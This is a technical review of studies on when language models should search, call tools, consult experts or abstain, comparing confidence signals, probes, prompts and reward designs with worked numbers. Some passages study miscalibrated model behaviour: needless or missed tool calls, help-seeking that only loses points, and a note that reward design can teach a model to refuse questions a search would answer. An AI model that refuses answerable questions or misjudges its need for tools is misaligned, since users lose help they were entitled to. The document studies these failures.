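Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested eight published retrieval methods and 27 general-purpose signals on the same 500 questions from each of six datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B and a keyword search over Wikipedia. Questions in Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly need one fact, while those in 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue need several. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. For each general-purpose signal, they trained classifiers to decide from its score whether to search once or not at all.

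The table gives the percentage of right answers and the average number of model calls and searches per question over the six datasets. The last row, from *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, shows a hypothetical trigger that detects without error whether the model's unaided answer is right.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Model calls | Searches |
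|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 28.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
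| Lexical similarity | 51.2 | 31.8 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Maximum token entropy | 50.6 | 31.2 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Ideal trigger | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

On questions that need one fact, plain token entropy did about as well as the purpose-built methods and used far fewer calls. With 500 questions per dataset, each score has a standard error of about two points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. *SeaKR* (2025) reports that its method outperforms earlier adaptive ones, but in this comparison the method scored below DRAGIN on all six datasets.

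The purpose-built methods did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where DRAGIN beat maximum token entropy by eight points. That advantage probably comes from searching several times rather than from better timing. IRCoT uses no measure of uncertainty and searches after each reasoning step until it reaches an answer. It scored 45.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, almost the same as DRAGIN, and 43.8% on HotpotQA, slightly more than DRAGIN.

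The simple signals were useful triggers on only two of the six datasets. On TriviaQA, maximum token entropy triggered a search on 22% of questions and still scored four points higher than searching every time. On Natural Questions, lexical similarity triggered a search on 58% and gained 1.6 points. On the other four, both signals triggered a search on at least 95% of questions. Searching every time would have used fewer model calls there, since it takes one call per question, while drafting an answer and then searching takes two. The table also seems to leave out some of the calls that lexical similarity needs. Its average of 1.8 covers one draft plus 0.8 for the answers after a search, but apparently not the extra samples that the method compares.

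The ideal trigger is nearly ten points more accurate than the best real signal on Natural Questions and about seven points more accurate on TriviaQA. Retrieval turns right answers wrong on 11.2% of Natural Questions items and 12.6% of TriviaQA items. The ideal trigger skips those searches, so it beats constant searching by the same margins. On TriviaQA, retrieval corrects wrong answers on only 10% of items, fewer than it makes wrong. Most of the ideal trigger's searches still don't correct an answer. On Natural Questions, it searches on all of the 55% of items that the model gets wrong alone, but retrieval corrects only 16 of those 55 points. A trigger that predicted when retrieval would correct an answer could reach the same accuracy with less than a third of the searches.

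The AUROCs help to explain the gap. They ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 for the five simple signals that the study examined most closely, from 0.51 to 0.62 for FLARE, and from 0.46 to 0.58 for DRAGIN. DRAGIN's were close to guessing, although its answers were among the best. Across methods, AUROC had almost no correlation with the share of right answers, so a method's success at answering questions is poor evidence that it detects gaps in the model's knowledge.

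SeaKR had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA, at 0.78, but with the threshold from its original paper it searched on every question from the three one-fact datasets, so the signal had no effect on when it searched there. On 2WikiMultiHopQA its AUROC was 0.37, so it tended to rank right answers as more doubtful than wrong ones.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained a trigger on one dataset and used it on another, the share of right answers usually fell by less than 4%, but the number of searches changed much more and tended to rise. A builder should therefore set the threshold on questions from the system's own users. The published scores for simple signals are also slightly inflated, because the study reports the best of several classifiers for each signal. All these results come from one small 2024 model, so the rankings may not hold for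 larger ones.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

In the methods above, software outside the model usually applies the threshold. If the model decides when to hand over, as the sub-agents in the Shopify assistant did, its decisions need to depend on its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether this holds for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all now superseded. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, each converted to multiple choice with four options.

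In the first phase, the models had to answer. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, and the scaled probability of its chosen option measured its confidence. In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain, and the prompt encouraged caution. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant documents. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

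As a trigger, though, these abstentions would have been wasteful. Between the two phases, GPT-4o's right answers fell from 637 to 300 and its wrong ones from 363 to 134. It lost 337 right answers and avoided 229 wrong ones, so about 60% of its abstentions were unnecessary. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If that held here, a harness that applied its own threshold to the probabilities could have accepted as many answers with far fewer errors.

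The third phase tested cause and effect by changing Gemma's hidden state directly (activation steering). Kumaran and colleagues took the average hidden state for 25 questions that Gemma had answered with high confidence and subtracted the average for 25 that it had answered with low confidence. All 50 answers were right, so the difference could not reflect correctness. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical breakdown, shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

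This is good evidence that something in the hidden state controls abstention, but it is less clear that confidence alone does. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining, so the difference they added may include a plain tendency to choose to abstain. Abstaining more also did little for the accuracy of Gemma's answers, which rose from 53.7% when it answered 93% of the questions to 59.2% when it answered only 33.5%.

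In the fourth phase, the prompt gave an explicit threshold, from 0% to 100%, and described the fifth option as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which makes it a form of escalation. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions, as they should, but GPT-4o didn't apply the number as stated. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

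with both in per cent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was far above the threshold in the prompt. Gemma hardly abstained at all with the same prompt until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at that threshold, and with the other seven it did so less often. They dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. A builder who writes "ask for help if you are less than 70% sure" should therefore measure what the model does with that instruction, or let the harness apply the threshold.

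The stated grades also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after allowing for token probabilities. A model's decision to abstain thus depends partly on a self-assessment that is worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which may be one reason so many of GPT-4o's abstentions were unnecessary.

### Matching the signal to access and budget

Where token probabilities are available, token entropy is a sensible first choice, because it takes almost no extra compute and did about as well in the Llama comparison as signals that need more. Before using any signal, builders should check that it beats both always searching and never searching on their own questions.

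| What the builder has | Signal to try | Added cost per question | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, small budget | Stated confidence | A few tokens or one short call | The model gives nearly every answer the same figure |
| Text only, budget for several calls | Agreement among samples, or semantic entropy from group shares | Several more answers, plus comparisons | The model repeats the same mistake |
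| Token probabilities | Mean or maximum token entropy | None beyond the draft answer | Doubt about wording looks like ignorance |
| Internal access and labelled questions | Hidden-state probe | Very little, and no draft needed | The probe misjudges unfamiliar kinds of question |
| Weights and a budget for training | Trained marker | About one token | The marker repeats errors in its labels and needs retraining when the model changes |
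| Records of which questions needed a search, but no internal access | Question classifier, as in Adaptive-RAG | One call to a small model | The records no longer fit after a change of model |

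## Getting the model to call a tool when it needs one

An accurate signal doesn't help if it has no effect on whether the model calls a tool. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence, but whether a model calls a tool often depends much less on whether it needs one.

### Defining need for each model

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define tool necessity separately for each model, because a problem that one model solves easily may be beyond another. They ask each model the same question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its choice of words. They count the model as needing a tool for that question unless all ten answers are right.

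They tested four open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. By this definition, Llama-3.2-3B needed a calculator for 52% of the arithmetic problems and Qwen3-8B for 14%. The models were then given a calculator or a search tool and could choose whether to use it. The table shows the share of all questions on which a model failed to call a tool it needed, or called one it did not need.

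| Model | Arithmetic, missed calls | Arithmetic, needless calls | TruthfulQA, missed calls | TruthfulQA, needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% |

Together, the two kinds of error affected 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of TruthfulQA questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often but searched too little, so a general bias for or against tools cannot explain the errors. On TruthfulQA, the models searched on 26% to 43% of the questions where they needed a tool and on 17% to 34% of those where they did not.

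The ten-run test is strict. A model that is right nine times out of ten has only a 35% chance of giving ten right answers in a row, so it will usually count as needing a tool, although a tool could add little. Raising the number of runs from 5 to 15 increased the average share of TruthfulQA questions that counted as needing a tool from 22.5% to 31.4%. A tool also doesn't always help when the model needs one, so some of the missed calls in the table would not have been worth making.

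A model may instead need to ask the user for a missing detail or admit that the available tools can't help. When2Call, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a model can tell these cases from those where it should call a tool.

### Where the decision goes wrong

A model might fail to call a tool it needs because its hidden states don't encode the need, or because they do but this doesn't affect its output. To separate these explanations, Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on each model's hidden states, one to predict whether the model needed a tool and the other to predict whether it was about to call one. They scored both by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 at many points in most models. The call probe did so on both datasets in nearly every model.

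Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and its prediction of need, or of a call, gets stronger the further a state lies in that direction. The two directions were almost at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its first word, whereas they should be similar if the model based its calls on need. The same was true of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, where the cosine between them was −0.02 on arithmetic and 0.03 on TruthfulQA (1 would mean the same direction). So a hidden state can move a long way towards "tool needed" without moving towards a call.

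For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers then compared whether each question required a tool, whether the need probe predicted that it did, and whether the model called one. In by far the largest group of errors, the probe was correct but the model did the opposite of what the probe predicted. Many of these errors occurred where the probe was nearly certain, so they were not just borderline cases.

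That comparison probably overstates the probe's performance, because it seems to include the questions used to train it. A more convincing test used held-out questions. The software forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted a need and blocked the call otherwise, so any remaining mismatch was the probe's error. On arithmetic, the mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

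The probe's gains on TruthfulQA are smaller when measured against a policy of never searching. The two models needed a tool for only 26% and 28% of the questions, so never searching would have produced mismatches at about those rates, slightly lower than the rates from the models' own choices. The probe's mismatch rates were roughly 6 and 12 points below those of never searching. The test measured only whether calls matched need, not whether the final answers improved.

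The need probe was trained on labelled examples, and its success shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts whether a tool is needed. This does not establish that the models know when they need a tool and fail to act, because a model may not use that information as a judgement about itself. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is correlational. The evidence for the call direction is causal, because shifting the hidden state along that direction reversed between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions, depending on the model and task. Builders can use both results without settling what the model knows, since software can use the probe to predict need and then control whether the model calls the tool.

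### A search audit of commercial products

A similar gap appears in at least one commercial product. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 with their vendors' own web search. Half of the 400 multiple-choice questions covered widely known facts, and the other half covered details from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models had probably never seen in training. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer".

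GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 1% of the familiar ones. Both answered 83% of the news questions correctly. Mistral Small answered 42% correctly. It searched on 39 of its 191 valid news questions and got 38 of them right. On the other 152, it abstained 90 times, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong.

The harness could have used each of those 90 abstentions to trigger a search. If those searches had led to a right answer 84% of the time, as GPT-5 mini's did, Mistral Small would have gained about 76 right answers, for a total of 156 out of 191, or 82%. That would have put it level with the two products that searched on their own. The estimate is rough, because the questions Mistral Small abstained on may have been harder to search for.

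GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did well partly because of how the questions were worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a year, a word such as "recent" or another cue to a current event, compared with one of the 200 familiar questions. With such a cue, the two models searched 98% to 99% of the time. Without one, GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 77%. Mistral Small's rate fell from 34% with a cue to 2% without one. The models may therefore have been responding more to the type of question than to a gap in their own knowledge.

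The models were also tested under different conditions, which weakens the comparison. The instructions limited searches to current information or obscure facts, but a bug kept GPT-5 mini from receiving them. Each model answered each question once, so random variation between runs is unknown. The code marked every Gemini 2.5 Flash response as a search, so the study could not measure when that model searched, and it could not verify the search indicator for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some questions had wrong answer keys or referred to "the article" without naming it, which may explain why even the best two products abstained after searching on about 12% of the questions.

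### Asking for help that can only lose points

The opposite error is to ask for help whatever it costs. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions with an extra option to consult an expert. A right answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned nothing. Consulting incurred a fixed fee and a charge for waiting. The prompt stated these costs and the expert's accuracy, so a model that wanted the highest expected score should have consulted only when

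confidence < expert accuracy − fee − waiting cost

With an expert who is right 80% of the time, no fee and a waiting penalty of 0.1 points, the model should consult the expert when its confidence is below 70%. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, consulting is never worthwhile, because even a right answer from the expert leaves the model with −0.5 points, while answering wrongly on its own leaves it with 0. The seven models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials at that penalty.

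All seven models asked for help more often when they were less sure, but they mostly failed to account for the expert's accuracy and the cost of asking. When help was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, consultation should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points under the rule. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. In four models, adding a waiting cost of 0.1 points increased requests by 12 to 14 percentage points.

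The models had to choose in a single token with their reasoning mode off, so they had no room to work out the penalties. A wider check of 46 models, including the recent GPT-6 Sol, suggests the error is common but not universal. At the highest penalty for waiting, 28 of the 46 requested help at a rate reliably above 5%, and 16 at a rate reliably above 50%.

Giving models the expected score of each action helped them choose the better one, but it also made some models' own answers less accurate. In a task with only numbers and no question to answer, the seven models picked the better action 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, where 50% is chance. When the prompt stated both expected scores, this rose to between 83.4% and 99.7%. Adding a table of the scores to science questions lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers, by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in one set of conditions.

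A harness can compare the scores outside the prompt, without changing the answers. You et al. tried this with eight small models that could consult Qwen3-32B on trivia questions. The rule chose between stored answers from the small model and Qwen3-32B, and it earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the small models' own choices did.

The gain came from taking account of the costs, not from recognising which questions a model would get wrong. A version of the rule that replaced the model's confidence in each answer with its overall accuracy, the same for every question, did just as well. This is evidence against relying on an abstention signal here, though the signal was the model's stated confidence, which is often weak. After calibration, one model's confidence ratings were the same for every question.

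### What a prompt can change

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called When2Tool to test such instructions. Its 18 simulated environments cover three reasons to use a tool: a calculation may be too large, a fact may be unknown, or a procedure may have too many steps to trace reliably. Each environment has three levels of difficulty. One easy question is how many squares a chessboard has, and one hard question is about a game the researchers invented. Without tools, six Qwen and Llama models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

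When the models had tools but no instruction about when to use them, they averaged roughly one to two calls per task in the 15 environments that don't require a chain of calls. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary reduced the average by only 0.06 calls per task. Telling them that tools were expensive and to be used sparingly reduced it by 0.46 but also lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

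That warning cut needed calls along with needless ones. With it, Qwen3-4B made 0.84 fewer calls per easy task, and its accuracy on those tasks fell by 14.5 points. On hard tasks, it made 0.48 fewer calls per task, and its accuracy fell by 20.3 points. That is a loss of about 17 points per call avoided on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. But the same prompt slightly raised the accuracy of both Llama models while reducing their calls, so a builder should test it on the model in use before ruling it out.

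Asking the model to reason about its need before acting was also unreliable. On easy tasks, it reduced the accuracy Qwen3-14B lost per saved call from 14.9 points to 6.6, but on hard tasks the loss was still 34.7 points. The Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

Cheng and colleagues tried a shorter version, in which the model first answers yes or no to whether it needs a tool. The replies correlated only weakly with measured need on arithmetic (0.07 to 0.23), and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question. The models then mostly acted in line with their replies, so the prompt made their behaviour more consistent with a poor judgement. Asking first changed the decision to call a tool on 18% to 49% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. A model's reply is therefore a poor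 guide to whether it will call a tool when it isn't asked first.

### Steering the first words of the response

When prompts fail, a builder with access to hidden states can steer the model without retraining it. Sun and colleagues call their method Probe&Prefill. They first force the model to attempt 900 training tasks without tools, label each by whether it succeeded, and train a probe on its hidden states to predict the label. For each new task:

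1. The model processes the prompt, as it would have to anyway, and the harness reads the hidden state at the last token from all layers.
2. The probe turns this into a probability that the model needs a tool.
3. The harness compares the probability with a threshold.
4. If it is below the threshold, the harness starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts it with "I need to use a tool for this question."
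5. The model continues from that sentence and either answers or calls the tool.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the probability is 0.3, the response would open with the sentence that promises a direct answer. A higher threshold means more calls are skipped. The model can still override the sentence, which is useful when the probe is wrong. Reading the state and running the probe together take less than a millisecond.

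Across six models, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average, but results varied widely between models. The clearest successes were two Qwen models. Qwen3-4B made 1,309 calls instead of 2,118, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.5%. Qwen3-14B made 1,227 calls instead of 2,211, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.4%. Accuracy fell by 4 points for Qwen3-32B and 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose by 5.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B.

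The two Llama results provide little evidence about how well the probe works. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 69% even at a threshold of 0.1, which left most of its calls in place, so the added sentence itself seems to have lowered the score. Llama-3.3-70B scored between 88% and 89% and made about 2,800 to 3,000 calls at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Which sentence it received evidently had little effect, so its gain can't be due to the probe accurately detecting when a tool was needed.

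A stricter version starts the response with the opening characters of either a final answer or a tool call, so the model can't ignore the probe's reading. At a threshold of 0.1, this brought Llama-3.1-8B back to 79.9%, about its normal score. But it made the Qwen models less accurate at the middle thresholds, because they could no longer override mistaken readings. For two of the six models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, the plain prompt to use tools sparingly lost less accuracy per saved call than Probe&Prefill did.

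The method can also add calls where a model makes too few. On tasks that need three calls in a row, each using the previous result, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 40% to 60% with 35% more calls, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 62% to 80% with 82% more. In a test on six question-answering datasets with real searches, Probe&Prefill cut Qwen3-4B's searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy. Both sets of results use the best threshold for each model, so they are somewhat optimistic.

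### Why need is easier to read in some tasks

The need probes in When2Tool had higher AUROCs than the probes Wu and colleagues trained for entity descriptions. Cheng and colleagues' probes were clearly weaker on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic, and this difference remains in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the need probe scored at least 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic, but at 40% of those tested on TruthfulQA.

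Cheng and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in the questions. An arithmetic problem's form shows how hard it is. A long chain of large numbers is harder than 21 + 59, and a probe can detect length and size without any information about the model's limits. The form of a factual question shows little about its difficulty, since "Who directed this film?" looks the same for a famous film and an obscure one.

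In When2Tool, a task's difficulty is unusually easy to see from the question. Many of the hard tasks involve numbers in the billions or trillions, hash functions with non-standard constants, or places and events that don't exist, so a probe can learn that such questions need a tool. Sun and colleagues found AUROCs of at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so the probe did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But each level mixes 15 kinds of task, some of which the models solve far more often than others, and recognising the kind of task would also raise the AUROC.

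Probes trained on three of the five environments in each category and tested on all five gave results close to those of the normal probes. Because three of the five test environments had also appeared in training, this is only limited evidence that the probes transfer to new kinds of task.

The two studies also label tasks differently. In When2Tool, a task needs a tool if the model fails a single unaided attempt, while Cheng and colleagues count a question as needing one unless the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten. This stricter test puts many borderline questions in the group that needs a tool, and those are presumably the hardest to classify. The scores aren't directly comparable, because one study used AUROC and the other the Matthews coefficient. For a builder whose users ask about obscure facts, the TruthfulQA results are probably the better guide. Collecting labels from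 those users' questions need not take long, because the When2Tool probes had AUROCs above 0.81 with only 90 labelled tasks.

### Making searches cost something in training

Retraining takes the most effort, and training a model to copy good examples may not be enough. Sun et al. fine-tuned models on 900 and on 6,000 examples, and neither set consistently reduced tool calls. You et al. had more success with training that accounted for the costs and the model's measured confidence. On held-out questions, it cut the average shortfall from the best available choice by 59% to 87%. But the trained models were more likely than before to choose differently between two situations with the same expected score, and one of the three models did worse than before when waiting costs were higher than those used in training.

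A model can learn when a search is worthwhile through reinforcement learning. It tries each question several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) explains that most leading search agents learn from a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. This reward includes no penalty for searching, so it doesn't discourage unnecessary searches.

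*MMSearch-R1* (2025) shows the result in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Its training penalized searches and used a balanced mix of questions that did and did not need a search. When the researchers removed either the penalty or the balance, the model was soon searching on nearly 100% of questions. With both in place, it searched far less and earned a comparable reward.

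MASH, a method from 2025, builds on the same idea with a pay-per-search reward, which credits right answers and penalizes each search. As an invented example, suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and each search subtracts 0.3.

| Question | Right without search | Right with search | Average reward without search | Average reward with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
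| Unfamiliar | 10% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Nearly hopeless | 5% | 15% | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The model gets a higher reward by answering the familiar question directly and searching on the unfamiliar one. This reward therefore trains the model to search when doing so raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.3, which is the value-of-information rule from earlier with v = 1 and c = 0.3.

Training compares individual attempts rather than using these averages. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the unfamiliar question. Two search and are right, for a reward of 0.7 each, one searches and is wrong, for −0.3, and one guesses wrongly, for 0. The mean reward is 0.275. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt by its distance from the mean, which gives +0.425 for each successful search, −0.575 for the failed search and −0.275 for the guess. (It then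 divides all four scores by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doesn't change their order.) The three searches average about +0.09, so over many such groups the model learns to search on questions of this kind, without anyone having to label in advance what it knows.

A model trained to search when it needs to can also be used to detect questions it can't answer. If the system removes the search engine, the model still writes a search request when it meets an unfamiliar question, and the harness can treat that request as "I don't know". The MASH paper reports that this separates questions the model can answer from those it can't about as well as methods designed specifically to teach abstention. The same training run can therefore be used for products with or without search.

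The "nearly hopeless" row shows a weakness of the invented reward. A search raises the chance of a right answer by only 0.1 there, so guessing gets the highest reward. The model then makes no search request, which the harness would have treated as an abstention, and the user gets an answer that is wrong 95% of the time. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage such guesses if the model could also abstain for a reward of 0. But refusing is easier to learn than searching well, so a model given that option may learn to refuse questions that a search would have answered.

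## Deciding after a search whether to search again, answer or abstain

After a search returns some text, the system must decide whether to search again with a different query, answer with what it has, or abstain. Suppose the model looks up the director of the little-known 1960s film and gets a page about the film that lists the cast, the studio and the year of release, but not the director. The choice now depends on what the documents contain as well as on what the model knows, so a signal read before the search isn't enough to make it.

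### Whether the documents settle the question

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define retrieved documents as sufficient if they support a definite, plausible answer to the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, show how sufficient text differs from merely relevant text, using the question of which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one about what a 404 error means and what causes it is relevant but insufficient.

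The test doesn't require the answer to be true, so it can be used in a live system, where nobody has the right answer to compare with. But a document that names the wrong laboratory would also pass, so passing doesn't guarantee that the source is reliable.

A language model can apply the test fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult pairs of question and text. FLAMe, a smaller model trained to grade text, agreed on 88%. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to apply the test to three benchmarks. On two, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, Gemini labelled the retrieved text insufficient for more than half of the questions.

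Models abstained less often when they had documents. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this fall is intended, because documents let a model answer questions it would otherwise have to decline. The harm comes when models wrongly answer questions that the documents don't resolve. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, an open Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the first figure seems to cover all questions and the second only those with insufficient documents, which may be harder.

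Joren and colleagues conclude that models given insufficient text tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain. But on the 52 questions with insufficient text in their own human-labelled set, five models more often abstained. They abstained 50% to 73% of the time and answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time. The set is small and deliberately difficult, but the disagreement suggests that the rate of wrong answers depends heavily on the questions.

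Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the larger models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from the model's training, some combined a fact from the text with others from training, and some were lucky yes-or-no guesses. Joren and colleagues therefore used a simple regression to predict errors from both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence in its answer. On HotpotQA, at the strictest thresholds, this made the answers Gemma gave more than 10% more accurate than using confidence alone. For Gemini, the gain was more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% right, the regression gave the label no weight.

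Training a model to abstain when the text was insufficient did not work. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of them. On MuSiQue, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Choosing the 400 examples at random or only from those with insufficient text made no clear difference.

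A sufficiency check can also direct the next search. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe a Google product in which a checking agent reads the question, the retrieved text and a draft answer, and writes down what is missing. If a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds only the medications and diet, the system next searches for rashes or adverse events.

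Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections, and that its accuracy on factual benchmarks was up to 34% higher than a standard retrieval system's. The system also plans its searches and splits up queries, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the check. The announcement gives no results on abstention, which matters when repeated searches can't find the missing information.

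### Searching for answers that do not exist

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University tested nine models on 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable, in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026). An unanswerable question may concern the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay) or lack a necessary detail (the capital of Georgia, which may be the country or the US state). They tested each model without search and then with a Wikipedia search tool that it could call up to ten times per question. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human ones 84% of the time.

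With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%. The share of unanswerable questions on which the models correctly abstained fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which had the highest abstention score of the nine without search (60.8%) and the lowest with it (27.5%). The other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. (The nine scores without search average 53.6%, not the printed 54.7%, so the overall loss is closer to six points.) Search did little damage to abstention for most of the models, but their abstention was already poor without it. They did worst on questions with a missing detail, where the average fell from 27.7% to 22.0%.

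The content of the retrieved documents made a much larger difference. Xie and colleagues used a model to sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into positive ones, which seemed to support an answer, and negative ones, which indicated that there was none, for instance by stating that something is unknown. Six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when the search returned only positive documents, and 89% to 99% of the time when it returned only negative ones.

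The negative documents may not explain the whole gap, because they tend to exist for famous unsolved problems, which are also easy to recognise as unsolved. Negative documents are scarce, making up 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. Adding ten synthetic ones to the collection for every question raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search tool ranked them too low.

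### Tokens per correctness

To measure what extra searching costs, Xie and colleagues define tokens per correctness, or TPC:

TPC = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses

cost of one question = g + 0.25x + 500s

Here g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. The weights reflect typical commercial prices. A correct response is a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one.

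Suppose that a model handles ten questions, and for each it writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once. The tokens read count as 300 and the search as 500, so the total for each question is 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000. If six responses are correct, the TPC is 10,000 / 6, or about 1,667. If the model then searches a second time on every question, reads 600 more tokens per question and gets no more responses right, the TPC rises to 2,750.

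Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they raised the search limit for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off at around seven searches. As the limit rose, correct abstentions declined and TPC kept rising.

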